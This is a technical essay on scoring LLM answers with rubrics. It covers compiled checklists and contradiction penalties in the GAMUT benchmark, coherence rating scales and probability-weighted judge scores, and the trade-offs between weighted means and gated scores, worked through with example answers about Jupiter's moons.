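An answer passes the order check if the steps it includes are in the right sequence, even if other steps are missing. An answer with only one step therefore passes, and only the separate checks for each step lower its score.

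In 2003, TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, divided the facts for each question by importance into "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are good to have. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this method with a language model. Their main score counts only the vital facts. *MAD-Fact* applies importance weights to precision as well as recall, so an error about a central fact lowers the score more than one about a detail.

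### Compiling a list of seven dishes

Suppose the key for the chickpea question has an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes: hummus, falafel, chana masala, socca, panelle, cocido and lablabi. GAMUT's rules turn it into eight checks:

- one Answer-Critical check that the answer mentions at least two of the seven, with all seven named in the check
- seven Valuable checks, one for each dish

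An answer that names hummus and falafel passes the Answer-Critical check and two of the seven Valuable checks, so it scores 1 and 2/7 on those tiers. GAMUT weights the Answer-Critical, Valuable and Context tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This question has no Context checks, so that tier's weight goes to the other two. If it is divided in proportion to their existing weights, the answer scores 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/7 = 0.76. An answer naming any other two dishes from the list would score the same, and one naming all seven would score 1.

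For a list of more than seven options, the rules replace the checks for individual options with higher thresholds for the number of options named, because dozens of minor checks would dominate the rubric. A list of twelve might have an Answer-Critical check for naming at least two options and Valuable checks for naming at least five and all twelve.

Under GAMUT's rules, naming a dish outside the list doesn't change the score. That is reasonable if an answer adds pasta e ceci, a real chickpea dish that the key lacks. But an answer that adds guacamole, which contains no chickpeas, also loses no points unless the false claim contradicts one of the checks. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark about professional spreadsheets, is much stricter. In 39 of its tasks, one criterion requires every item of a set and another forbids any other item. This suits a closed set, such as all the codes in a workbook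 that concern one subject, but would be unfair for chickpea dishes. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research tools, makes criteria about specific examples optional unless the prompt explicitly requires those examples. For an open list, GAMUT could sensibly add a criterion that penalizes any dish without chickpeas.

### The tier formula and the two moon answers

The judge gives each check one of four verdicts. If M is the number of checks in a tier that the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts, the tier's score is

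s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A contradiction subtracts 2 from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator.

If all eight moon figures are in the same tier, Answer A meets six checks, misses one and contradicts one. Answer B meets four and misses four.

A: (6 − 2) / (6 + 1 + 2) = 4/9 = 0.44

B: 4 / (4 + 4) = 1/2 = 0.50

Answer B now scores higher, although Answer A has more correct facts. Answer A would have scored 7/8, or 0.88, with the right diameter for Europa, and 0.75 with no diameter at all. The wrong diameter lowers its score to 0.44, a drop more than three times as large as the omission would have caused. If a contradiction counted once in the denominator instead of twice, the two answers would tie at 0.50.

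The choice of tiers matters even more. Answer B wins by 0.67 to 0.38 if the diameters are Answer-Critical and the orbital periods are Valuable, but Answer A wins by 0.57 to 0.33 if the tiers are swapped.

The result also depends on whether the judge treats 3,212 km as a contradiction. GAMUT's instructions to the judge use the example of an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches. "Around 270" meets the check, "between 250 and 300" partly meets it, and 340 contradicts it. Answer A's figure is 2.9% too high, which none of these examples covers. Under the same instructions, an answer with "wrong specifics" partly meets a check, but a substantive factual error contradicts it. If the judge chose "partly meets", Answer A would score 6.5/8, or 0.81, and win easily.

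### Why a penalty of 2?

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues want a cautious answer to outrank a confident but wrong one. That is a good reason to penalize a contradiction more than an omission, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should be 2. For the moon answers, Answer A wins with any penalty below 5/3.

One way to choose a penalty is to decide how sure a model should be before it states a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this to single questions on which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above two thirds.

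GAMUT's formula sets a slightly higher threshold for including an uncertain fact. Suppose a model gives six moon figures correctly and omits the other two, for a score of 0.75. Adding Europa's diameter would gain 0.125 if it is right and lose 0.306 if it is wrong, so adding it raises the expected score only if the figure is at least 71% likely to be right. That threshold may be acceptable for a school project, but it would be dangerously low for a drug dose.

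*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also recommends stating in the question how confident a model must be to answer. Otherwise, no single model will be best, because cautious models score better under high penalties and bolder ones score better under low penalties. GAMUT doesn't tell the models about its penalty.

The published shares of each verdict allow a rough check of how much GAMUT's ranking depends on this choice. The table below applies the tier formula to each model's overall shares, as if all checks were in one tier. With a penalty of 2, this puts all 14 models in the same order as the official scores, although the scores themselves are 3 to 8 points lower. These are the results, in percent, for the five highest-ranked models:

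| Model | Contradiction treated as omission | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 | 56.9 | 50.7 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.0 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 45.7 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 52.0 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7 | 50.5 | 43.0 | 24.5 |

Of the five models in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 contradicts the key least often but leaves out the most. It ranks fifth with a contradiction penalty of 1, third with a penalty of 2 and narrowly first with a penalty of 5.

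In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found a similar effect when they compared three commercial systems, including their own company's, that answer questions from a set of documents. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy, at 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's scored highest at every penalty from 1 to 9.

Another option is to report completeness and correctness as separate scores. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) do this in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, though they adopt GAMUT's idea of compiling structured items into yes-or-no checks. This seems better than a combined score whenever readers can use two numbers.

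### What the benchmark found

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is and how to prepare it. The average rubric has 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 5.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7% on a text-only version that names the subject, so part of the difficulty is recognizing what is in the photograph. Stronger models than these are available at the end of 2026.

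The models missed between 28.5% and 68.3% of the checks and contradicted between 2.6% and 11.5%. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues conclude that omission is the main failure, but the benchmark's design exaggerates the difference. An answer can easily miss a check for hummus but could hardly contradict it, and false statements unrelated to any check aren't counted.

A flat list of required facts would be wrong for most of the questions, since 86% have a flexible list and 17% have a process. The paper's claim that it would be wrong for all of the 98% that need something beyond simple knowledge is too strong, because that 98% includes questions with strict lists, which compile into a flat list.

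Models tend to do better on the facts that matter most. Jafari and colleagues found this with their importance weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.9% on GAMUT's Answer-Critical checks, 51.9% on Valuable ones and 45.1% on Context. Medicine may be different, since Jiang and colleagues cite a study of five difficult clinical scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. They therefore want a missing safety-critical fact to cap the whole score, whereas in GAMUT other facts can make up for it. Only about 1% of GAMUT's content is medical, so its results are weak evidence about such cases.

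### Judges, people and the keys

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores within 1.8 points of Gemini's. A third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher, with a few changes in the order.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues say that no judge favours its own answers, but the Qwen judge's scores give some reason to doubt this. The judge raised its own score by 11.0 points, compared with an average of 6.7 for the other models, which put it ahead of GPT-4o. It also moved a smaller Qwen model ahead of two Llama models. The two Qwen models contradicted the key most often, so a judge that missed contradictions would help them even if it were unbiased. However, two Llama models with nearly as many contradictions as the larger Qwen model gained only 4.5 points each.

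Even perfect agreement between the judges wouldn't show that people agree with them. All three judges used the same keys, so they would all repeat any mistake in a key. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Three Claude models graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, and a report had to pass every check. The judges agreed within a few points, but about 96% of the correct reports passed with hand-written checks and about 4% with checks written by a model. The model's checks required things that the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. Mistakes in the keys should affect GAMUT much less, because GAMUT averages over checks and people revised its keys.

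Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed GAMUT's questions, researched and drafted its keys, did the main judging and scored highest. Claude's scores were nearly identical, so biased judging is unlikely to explain Gemini's win, but the keys could still favour the kind of content Gemini tends to include. A small in-house team revised the drafts because a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on them. The importance tiers also came from Gemini's drafts, and models may label too many facts essential. In a study by Pradeep and colleagues, a model labelled 66% to 70% of its facts vital, while people answering the same questions labelled 59% to 61% of theirs vital.

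The grading is also less mechanical than the description suggests. The "fixed rules" are prompt instructions that a model follows when it writes the checks. Between 9% and 14% of the verdicts were "partly meets", so the checks aren't strictly yes-or-no, and they raise the same doubts about partial credit as Sharma and colleagues' third verdict. GAMUT's judge also receives all the checks for an answer at once, with an instruction to grade "holistically, not mechanistically".

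Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Pradeep and colleagues compared their own method with human graders, using 45 sets of answers submitted to TREC in 2024. When a model both wrote the list of facts and matched them to the answers, its rankings of whole systems correlated with human rankings at 0.73 to 0.90, but the average correlation for individual questions was only 0.36 to 0.54. The per-question correlation was higher when people had edited the facts and the model only did the matching, rising from 0.49 to 0.66 in one comparison. GAMUT's keys are closer to this second arrangement, so its ranking of models is probably more reliable than its score for any single answer.

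## Rating coherence on a scale of a few points

Coherence is how well an answer is ordered and connected, whether or not it is true. An answer can match every entry in the answer key and still be hard to follow. Coherence has no such key and comes in degrees, so graders usually rate it on a scale of a few points.

Two invented answers about Jupiter's four largest moons show how the definition applies. The first begins, "Io is the closest of the four to Jupiter. It is 4,900 km across and circles the planet in 2.4 days. Europa comes next and is slightly smaller, at 4,100 km." It continues in the same way through Ganymede and Callisto, and all eight of its figures are wrong. The second begins, "Callisto circles Jupiter in 16.69 days. Io is 3,643 km across. Ganymede takes 7.15 days. Europa is 3,122 km across." It keeps jumping between moons, but all eight of its figures are correct. The first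 answer should get a high coherence rating despite its fact recall of 0, and the second a low rating despite its fact recall of 1. A grader who lowers the first answer's coherence rating because its figures are wrong is penalizing errors that fact recall already counts.

Coherence also differs from fluency, which is the quality of individual sentences. The jumbled answer is hard to follow even though each of its sentences is fluent. Coherence differs from completeness too, since an answer that describes only Io can be coherent. It also differs from obeying a constraint on order, since an answer that covers the moons from largest to smallest is easy to follow but fails the requirement to go outward from Jupiter.

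Self-contradiction is harder to assign to one score. If an answer gives Europa's diameter as 3,122 km in one sentence and 3,212 km in another, the reader is confused and one of the figures is false. The rubric should specify which score this lowers. When the answer key covers the fact, it seems simplest to lower only the factual score.

### From the DUC guidelines to G-Eval

The most widely copied wording comes from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarization systems. *MeanSum* (2018) reproduces DUC's 2005 definitions, which list "structure and coherence" separately from grammaticality and unnecessary repetition. Confusingly, *MeanSum* treats all of these as dimensions of fluency. Workers rated the summaries without seeing the original reviews, because readers can judge whether a text is coherent without its source.

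In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance (the choice of important content) and consistency (whether the article supports the summary). They define coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and quote the Document Understanding Conference's requirement that a summary "build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". The definition is circular, and the published instructions don't describe what a 2 or a 4 looks like.

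The results still show that people can separate coherence from fluency. The reference summaries, many of which were bullet points joined into a paragraph, averaged 4.79 for fluency but only 3.26 for coherence. An article's first three sentences, which a journalist wrote to follow one another, scored 4.16 for coherence when copied as the summary, about as high as the best system.

One pair of summaries also shows how the order of information can affect accuracy. The article is about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. The experts gave 5 on all four qualities to a summary that starts with the guard. The other summary has much the same content but starts with the tourist and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to have fallen. It also describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 4.7 for fluency, 2.7 for coherence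 and 2.0 for consistency. The misplaced pronoun can reasonably lower both coherence and consistency, because it makes the text confusing and misleading.

Evaluations differ in which rating covers repetition. DUC listed it separately, while SummEval's instructions penalize it under relevance. *Why Do You Feel This Way?* (2022), a study of summaries of emotional posts, uses DUC's wording but counts repetition as a coherence error. When one SummEval summary repeated words and phrases, the experts marked down its fluency most. A rubric that combines several ratings should assign repetition to only one of them.

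The three experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha over all four qualities was 0.41 at first and 0.71 after they rechecked the largest differences. But they could see one another's scores while rechecking, so 0.71 probably overstates how much independent experts would agree. They still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) turned SummEval's instructions into a prompt for an LLM judge. The prompt copies the definition of coherence almost word for word, along with a request to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a person at a screen. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) still uses this template, including that request, to rate fluency and relevance.

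G-Eval also has the model write its own evaluation steps. The steps for coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points. This check measures completeness, so a well-ordered summary that leaves out a key point may get a lower coherence rating than it deserves.

### Describing the levels

A scale works better if each level has a description, because otherwise every grader has to invent one. Three levels are enough for the question about the moons:

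| Rating | What the answer is like |
|---|---|
| 3 | The order makes sense, each sentence connects to what comes before, and the reader never has to go back. |
| 2 | The reader can see the overall order but has trouble in places, for example with a sudden jump, an unclear "it" or a run of unconnected statements. |
| 1 | The reader can't see any order, and shuffling the sentences would make little difference. |

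The grader should ignore whether the facts are right and how many there are. The false answer then gets a 3 and the jumbled one a 1. Answer B gets a 2 if it lists the four diameters in the right order without connecting them. Its missing orbital periods don't lower the score.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a five-point scale from an earlier study of written discourse and describes every level. A response scores 1 if it is missing or made in bad faith, such as random words. Real attempts score 2 (minimal), 3 (variable), 4 (mostly coherent) or 5 (highly coherent).

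Their descriptions are much fuller than the ones above, but each covers clear ideas, links between them, and overall structure, so an answer with clear ideas and no structure fits two levels at once. The descriptions also mention grammar and word choice, which belong to fluency, and how well topics are developed, which is close to completeness. The top two levels differ mainly in degree, with "clear" ideas at 4 and "completely clear" ones at 5. A three-level scale avoids that distinction but can't separate a good answer from an excellent one.

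Other published coherence scales also take factual accuracy into account. *MC-Search* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of descriptions, from 0 to 5, for accuracy, coherence and two other ratings. A 1 means "mostly wrong", which makes sense for accuracy but not for coherence. *Position* (2026) includes a prompt for rating coherence from 0 to 100. The prompt requires an answer with no hallucinations for the top score, but also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A judge could therefore justify almost any score for the false moon answer.

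### Scores between the levels

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems when a judge simply outputs a rating. One number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominates. And judges usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many answers tie. Their solution uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a rating and p(sᵢ) is its probability. Suppose a judge using the three-point scale gives one answer a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 2, and gives another answer 55% and 45%. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 2.70 and 2.55. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings of each summary and estimated the probabilities from how often each rating came up.

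The weighting improved coherence ratings only slightly, raising their rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval from 0.560 to 0.582. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 with no definition or evaluation steps gave a correlation of 0.513, so the written instructions probably helped more than the weighting did. UniEval, an older, specially trained evaluator, reached 0.575.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses this method, rating coherence on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the score is 34.

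Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, point out that the probabilities of the ratings may not add up to 1, because the judge could also begin its reply with a word such as "The". Suppose such words take 10% of the probability, leaving 63% for a 3 and 27% for a 2. G-Eval's formula then gives 2.43, although the balance between the two ratings is the same as in the example that scored 2.70. TrustJudge fixes this by rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It also asks for a rating from 1 to 100, to capture finer differences, and converts the result back to the original scale. For a scale of 1 to 5, the calculation should be

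E = Σⱼ sⱼ × p(sⱼ) / Σₖ p(sₖ)

S = 1 + (E − 1) × 4/99

where E is the average on the 100-point scale and S is the final score.

The formula printed in the paper multiplies E by 4/99 without the adjustments of 1, so a perfect 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5. This lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't affect rankings. The formula also applies an exponential function to the probabilities, whereas the text applies it to logits, the raw values from which a model calculates probabilities. Used as printed, the formula would put every E between 49.7 and 51.3. The experiments presumably used logits, which give the calculation above.

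Wang and colleagues tested how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its own choice when it compares them directly. These are the percentages of pairs with a conflict:

| Judge | Single rating | G-Eval's weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

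Most of the improvement comes from weighting scores by probability, which G-Eval already did. Some of it is automatic, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of the answers, and weighted scores are rarely equal. The test measured overall quality on general questions, so it is only indirect evidence about coherence. It also doesn't detect consistent errors, since a judge that favors the wrong answer in both its scores and its preferences has no conflicts.

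### What an average assumes

Weighted scores assume equal spacing between the ratings, as ordinary averages do. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 produces the same weighted score as one that puts all its probability on 2.

The level descriptions don't determine how the levels are spaced, and the spacing can change which answers average higher. Suppose a 1 is worth 0, a 2 is worth m, and a 3 is worth 1. Two answers rated 2 and 2 average m, while two rated 1 and 3 average 0.5. With equal spacing, m is 0.5 and the pairs tie. If a 2 is nearly as good as a 3, m might be 0.7, and the first pair averages higher. If a 2 is already hard to read, m might be 0.3, and the second pair averages higher.

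The same thing can happen when comparing models. Here are constructed results for three of them:

| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.30 |
| Q | 25% | 15% | 60% | 2.35 |
| R | 5% | 35% | 60% | 2.55 |

Q narrowly beats P on the usual mean, but P wins if m is above 0.57. R beats both for any m between 0 and 1, because it has at least as many 3s as either of them and more answers rated 2 or above. When the ranking depends on m, as it does for P and Q, it is better to report the share of answers at each level and let readers decide how bad a 2 is.

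### Does the range of the scale matter?

In January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ranges: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on each. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, which covered tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, detecting toxic text and rating summaries. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), in a version that also penalizes graders for being consistently stricter or more lenient than others:

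| Range | Among people | Among models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend the range from 0 to 5, but its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny, and the best range varied between benchmarks. For open-ended answers from MT-Bench, 0 to 10 did best. The differences may also be partly noise. When the researchers changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0 to 100 range varied between 0.704 and 0.784. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst ranges in the table, although the table's figures are averages of six models, which should vary less than a single model's.

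Graders could also use fractions on every scale, so a person who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5. The study therefore tested the range of numbers rather than how many levels a scale should have, and its results don't show whether three levels are better than five. For the models, the number of levels may have changed with the range, if they tended to give whole numbers as Liu and colleagues' judge did.

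The results for summaries from SummEval are more worrying. On the 0–5 range, the ICC was 0.930 for the average of 12 people but 0.573 for the average of six models. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because averaging over more graders raises the ICC. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction for this, gives about 0.87 for six people, still far above the models. For a single grader, it gives about 0.53 for a person and 0.18 for a model. The panel included a small model, Mistral 7B, and none of the six is among the strongest judges available at the end of 2026.

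A small average error can hide a model's difficulty in telling one summary from another. On SummEval, the models' average score differed from the people's by 10.0% of the range, about the same as the 10.2% for sentence similarity. But the ICC between people and models was 0.582 for summaries, compared with 0.905 for sentence similarity.

### Where coherence ratings go wrong

Coherence ratings separate models poorly partly because they bunch near the top of the scale. In the study by Sprejer and colleagues, an LLM judge gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters an average coherence of 4.95 out of 5 when it answered normally, so a more coherent model could hardly score higher. The scale could still detect a large loss of coherence. When the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller Llama model to change its style, its coherence fell to 2.24, compared with 4.62 when they asked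 for the style in the prompt.

Even a good judge's ratings can bunch at the top of the scale, since most answers from current models may really be easy to follow. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) left out fluency because many systems were already too fluent to tell apart. It had people judge coherence both on a seven-point scale and by ranking summaries of the same document. Ranking forces people to look for differences, but it doesn't show whether even the best answer is good.

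LLM judges may also reward a polished style. Liu and colleagues had G-Eval score summaries by professional writers and by GPT-3.5. On average it scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher, even when human judges had preferred the writer's. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same criteria for quality when it writes as when it judges. The evidence is weak, though, because people barely agreed about which summaries were better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), and the average scores differed by less than a quarter of a point. Words such as "moreover" and "therefore" could raise a coherence rating by making a text look connected when its ideas aren't.

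A third fault is spill-over, where one overall impression affects every rating. In Fabbri and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave the first summary of the guard's fall 3.4, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.8 on the four qualities. They gave the misleading summary 3.2, 3.4, 3.4 and 4.0, which hardly reflected its faults. Across all the summaries, the workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings.

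Model judges could have a similar problem because of how they represent judgments internally. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied a Qwen model's internal activity while it agreed or disagreed with 175 statements about values. They found one main direction along which the activity varied with the model's verdict. This direction had a correlation of 0.995 with the one that separates true from false statements about alphabetical order. Pushing the activity along it also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative.

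If a model represents "good" and "true" in nearly the same way, a false statement in an answer might well lower the coherence rating the model gives. But the experiments covered values, sentiment and simple facts, not rubric ratings, so this is only a possible explanation. To test whether factual errors affect coherence ratings, a designer can give a judge two versions of a well-ordered answer, one with correct figures and one with wrong ones. Both should get the same coherence rating.

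A correlation between two scores doesn't prove spill-over. Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between the coherence of an answer and whether it was correct. Their interventions damaged both at once. They also counted an answer as wrong if it gave no choice in the required format, and incoherent answers often lacked one.

Ratings also change when the prompt changes. Li and colleagues put each judge's scores from the three ranges on a common scale and measured how well they agreed. On SummEval, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.895 for Gemini but 0.597 for Mistral, although the summaries were identical. Some of the disagreement is random, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1 and might have given different scores even with an unchanged prompt. Still, it isn't safe to compare coherence scores from two papers that used different ranges, and rewording the rubric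 can change the scores further.

### Do people prefer coherent answers?

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human choices between two long answers. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, they measured nine aspects of each answer and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each aspect a weight for predicting which answer people prefer:

| Aspect | Weight | How they measured it |
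|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | G-Eval |
| Completeness | 0.41 | A prompt in the style of G-Eval |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | A formula based on word types |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | A yes-or-no verdict from a language model |
| Fluency | 0.09 | G-Eval |
| Factuality | 0.05 | VeriScore |
| Specificity | 0.04 | A trained classifier |
| Grammar | −0.04 | A grammar checker |
| Relevance | −0.31 | G-Eval |

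The regression predicted the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, which read the answers. Coherence had the largest weight. If the regression used ratings in points, one extra point of coherence multiplies the odds that people prefer an answer by about 1.8, with the other aspects held equal.

The weights depend on how well each tool measures its aspect, so they don't show that people care ten times more about coherence than about facts. A noisy measure of factuality would get a low weight even if facts mattered a lot. Most of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may not have checked the facts. The coherence score came from G-Eval, and if it suffers from spill-over, it partly measures overall quality, which would predict preference.

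The negative weight for relevance is also a reason for caution. Jahan and colleagues think long-winded answers may get high relevance scores even though people dislike them. Another explanation is that the coherence and relevance scores, which come from the same tool, tend to rise and fall together. A regression can then give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one, and neither weight means much on its own.

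### Yes-or-no questions instead of a scale

CheckEval, one of the rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, breaks a broad quality such as coherence into yes-or-no questions and scores the share of "yes" answers. For the moons, the questions might be:

- Can a reader see why the moons come in this order?
- Are the facts about each moon, or about each property, kept together?
- Does every "it" and "this" clearly refer to one thing?
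- Does each sentence connect to the one before it?

The false answer passes all four, and the jumbled one passes only the third. The main advantage of using questions is that they show why an answer scored low. They may also make graders more consistent, as they did for Qin and colleagues' experts, but those experts were grading how well answers followed instructions, where requirements are easier to separate. Sprejer and colleagues, citing Qin and colleagues' work, split style into several weighted criteria but kept a single rating for coherence.

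A good argument for keeping the coherence rating whole, rather than splitting it into separate questions, is that an answer can pass each question and still be incoherent. For example, an answer might begin, "Io is the closest of the four moons to Jupiter. Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. The solar system also contains dwarf planets, such as Pluto." Each sentence connects to the one before it, and no pronoun is unclear, but the text drifts from topic to topic. A designer could add the question "Does the answer develop a single line of thought?", but answering it requires a judgment about the whole text, much like the rating that the questions were supposed to replace.

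Yes-or-no questions also lose information about degree. A long answer fails the third question whether it contains one unclear "it" or a dozen. A similar loss may explain why one of Dhole and colleagues' judges compared arguments much less accurately when using yes-or-no verdicts than when using scores from 1 to 10.

For an answer of 150 words, the questions are probably better, because it has little room for more than a few specific faults. In a report of several pages, the main problem may be the overall structure, and a grader needs a rating for that. The questions can still help there if the grader answers them first and then has to explain any rating that doesn't fit the answers.

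## Combining the three scores into one

Whether Answer A or Answer B is better overall depends on how the evaluator combines the three scores.

Let C be the share of constraints met, F the fact recall and H the coherence rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The evaluator can report a profile, which is just the three numbers (C, F, H) side by side. A weighted mean turns them into one number, using weights that add up to 1:

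weighted mean = w₁C + w₂F + w₃H

A gate overrides the mean when a required criterion fails:

gated score = weighted mean if the answer meets every required criterion, and 0 otherwise

The moon rubric rates coherence from 1 to 3, so H = (rating − 1)/2. With equal weights and a gate on all four constraints, the results are:

| | C | F | H | Plain mean | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 |
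| Answer B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The choice of rescaling also affects the mean. Dividing the coherence rating by 3 would give an answer with the lowest rating a third of the credit for coherence and raise Answer B's mean to 0.72.

The gate gives the right result if the text has to fit a printed panel with room for 150 words, because Answer A is then too long to use. If a teacher can cut thirteen words from Answer A before handing it out, the mean is more accurate. With facts and coherence weighted equally, Answer B has a higher mean than Answer A only if the constraints get more than 60% of the weight.

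The profile suits a developer who wants to know what to fix, or readers who disagree about what matters. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on real questions from people affected by pancreatic cancer. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8%, but only 6.0% of its answers contained a factual error, tied for the lowest rate. A patient and a doctor might well weigh these two results differently.

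### What a gate costs

Taking the mean of the three scores can give too high a result to an answer that fails an important criterion. Aich and colleagues measure this with "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. In the moon rubric, the answer key has eight equally weighted entries and makes up a third of the score, so an otherwise perfect answer with one wrong figure keeps 23/24 of the score, or 96%.

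A gate, by contrast, magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of the constraints that answers meet. If these mistakes are independent, a gate on four constraints gives 19% of flawless answers a score of 0. The same mistakes would lower the plain mean by less than 2 points out of 100 on average. It therefore seems best to gate only on criteria that a program or a careful grader can check reliably.

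In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) scored the same answers with and without a gate. They gave three AI research tools 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants applied about 15 yes-or-no checks per task and rated five qualities, such as data integrity and analytical rigour, from 0 to 3. Half of the score is the share of checks passed and the other half is the average rating. The gate sets the score to 0 if any rating is 0.

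| Model | Without gate | With gate | Answers with a 0 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 of 70 |

The gate doesn't change the ranking, but it doubles o3's lead over each of the others. It barely lowers o3's score because o3's seven failed answers got 0 on all five qualities and had few points left to lose. Claude's failures were more often partial, so the gate removed more points from its score.

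Asthana and colleagues also applied an even stricter rule, which counted an answer as acceptable only if it had no 0 ratings, an average rating of at least 2.5 and at least 80% of its checks passed. By this rule, o3 had 11 acceptable answers and the other two models had 9 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule suits a client who needs finished work, but it is a poor way to tell which model is closer to producing it.

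Some medical benchmarks gate on everything. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a case in PhysicianBench counts as solved only if every checkpoint passes.

### HealthBench's formula and what clipping hides

HealthBench's criteria carry between −10 and 10 points. As in the two-verdict version of Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the score for one answer is:

score = points of all criteria met, including negative points / sum of the positive points

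The score can't exceed 1, but it can fall below 0. The rubric for the woman in labour has 75 positive points and five faults worth −10 each. An answer that earns 10 points and has three of the faults scores (10 − 30)/75 = −0.27.

Clipping replaces any score below 0 with 0 and any score above 1 with 1. Descriptions of HealthBench differ on whether to clip each answer's score or only the final average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official procedure, keeps negative scores for single answers and clips only the final average. *InclusionMed* describes the same rule for HealthBench Professional. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* clips every answer's score, as does the software by Rao and Callison-Burch.

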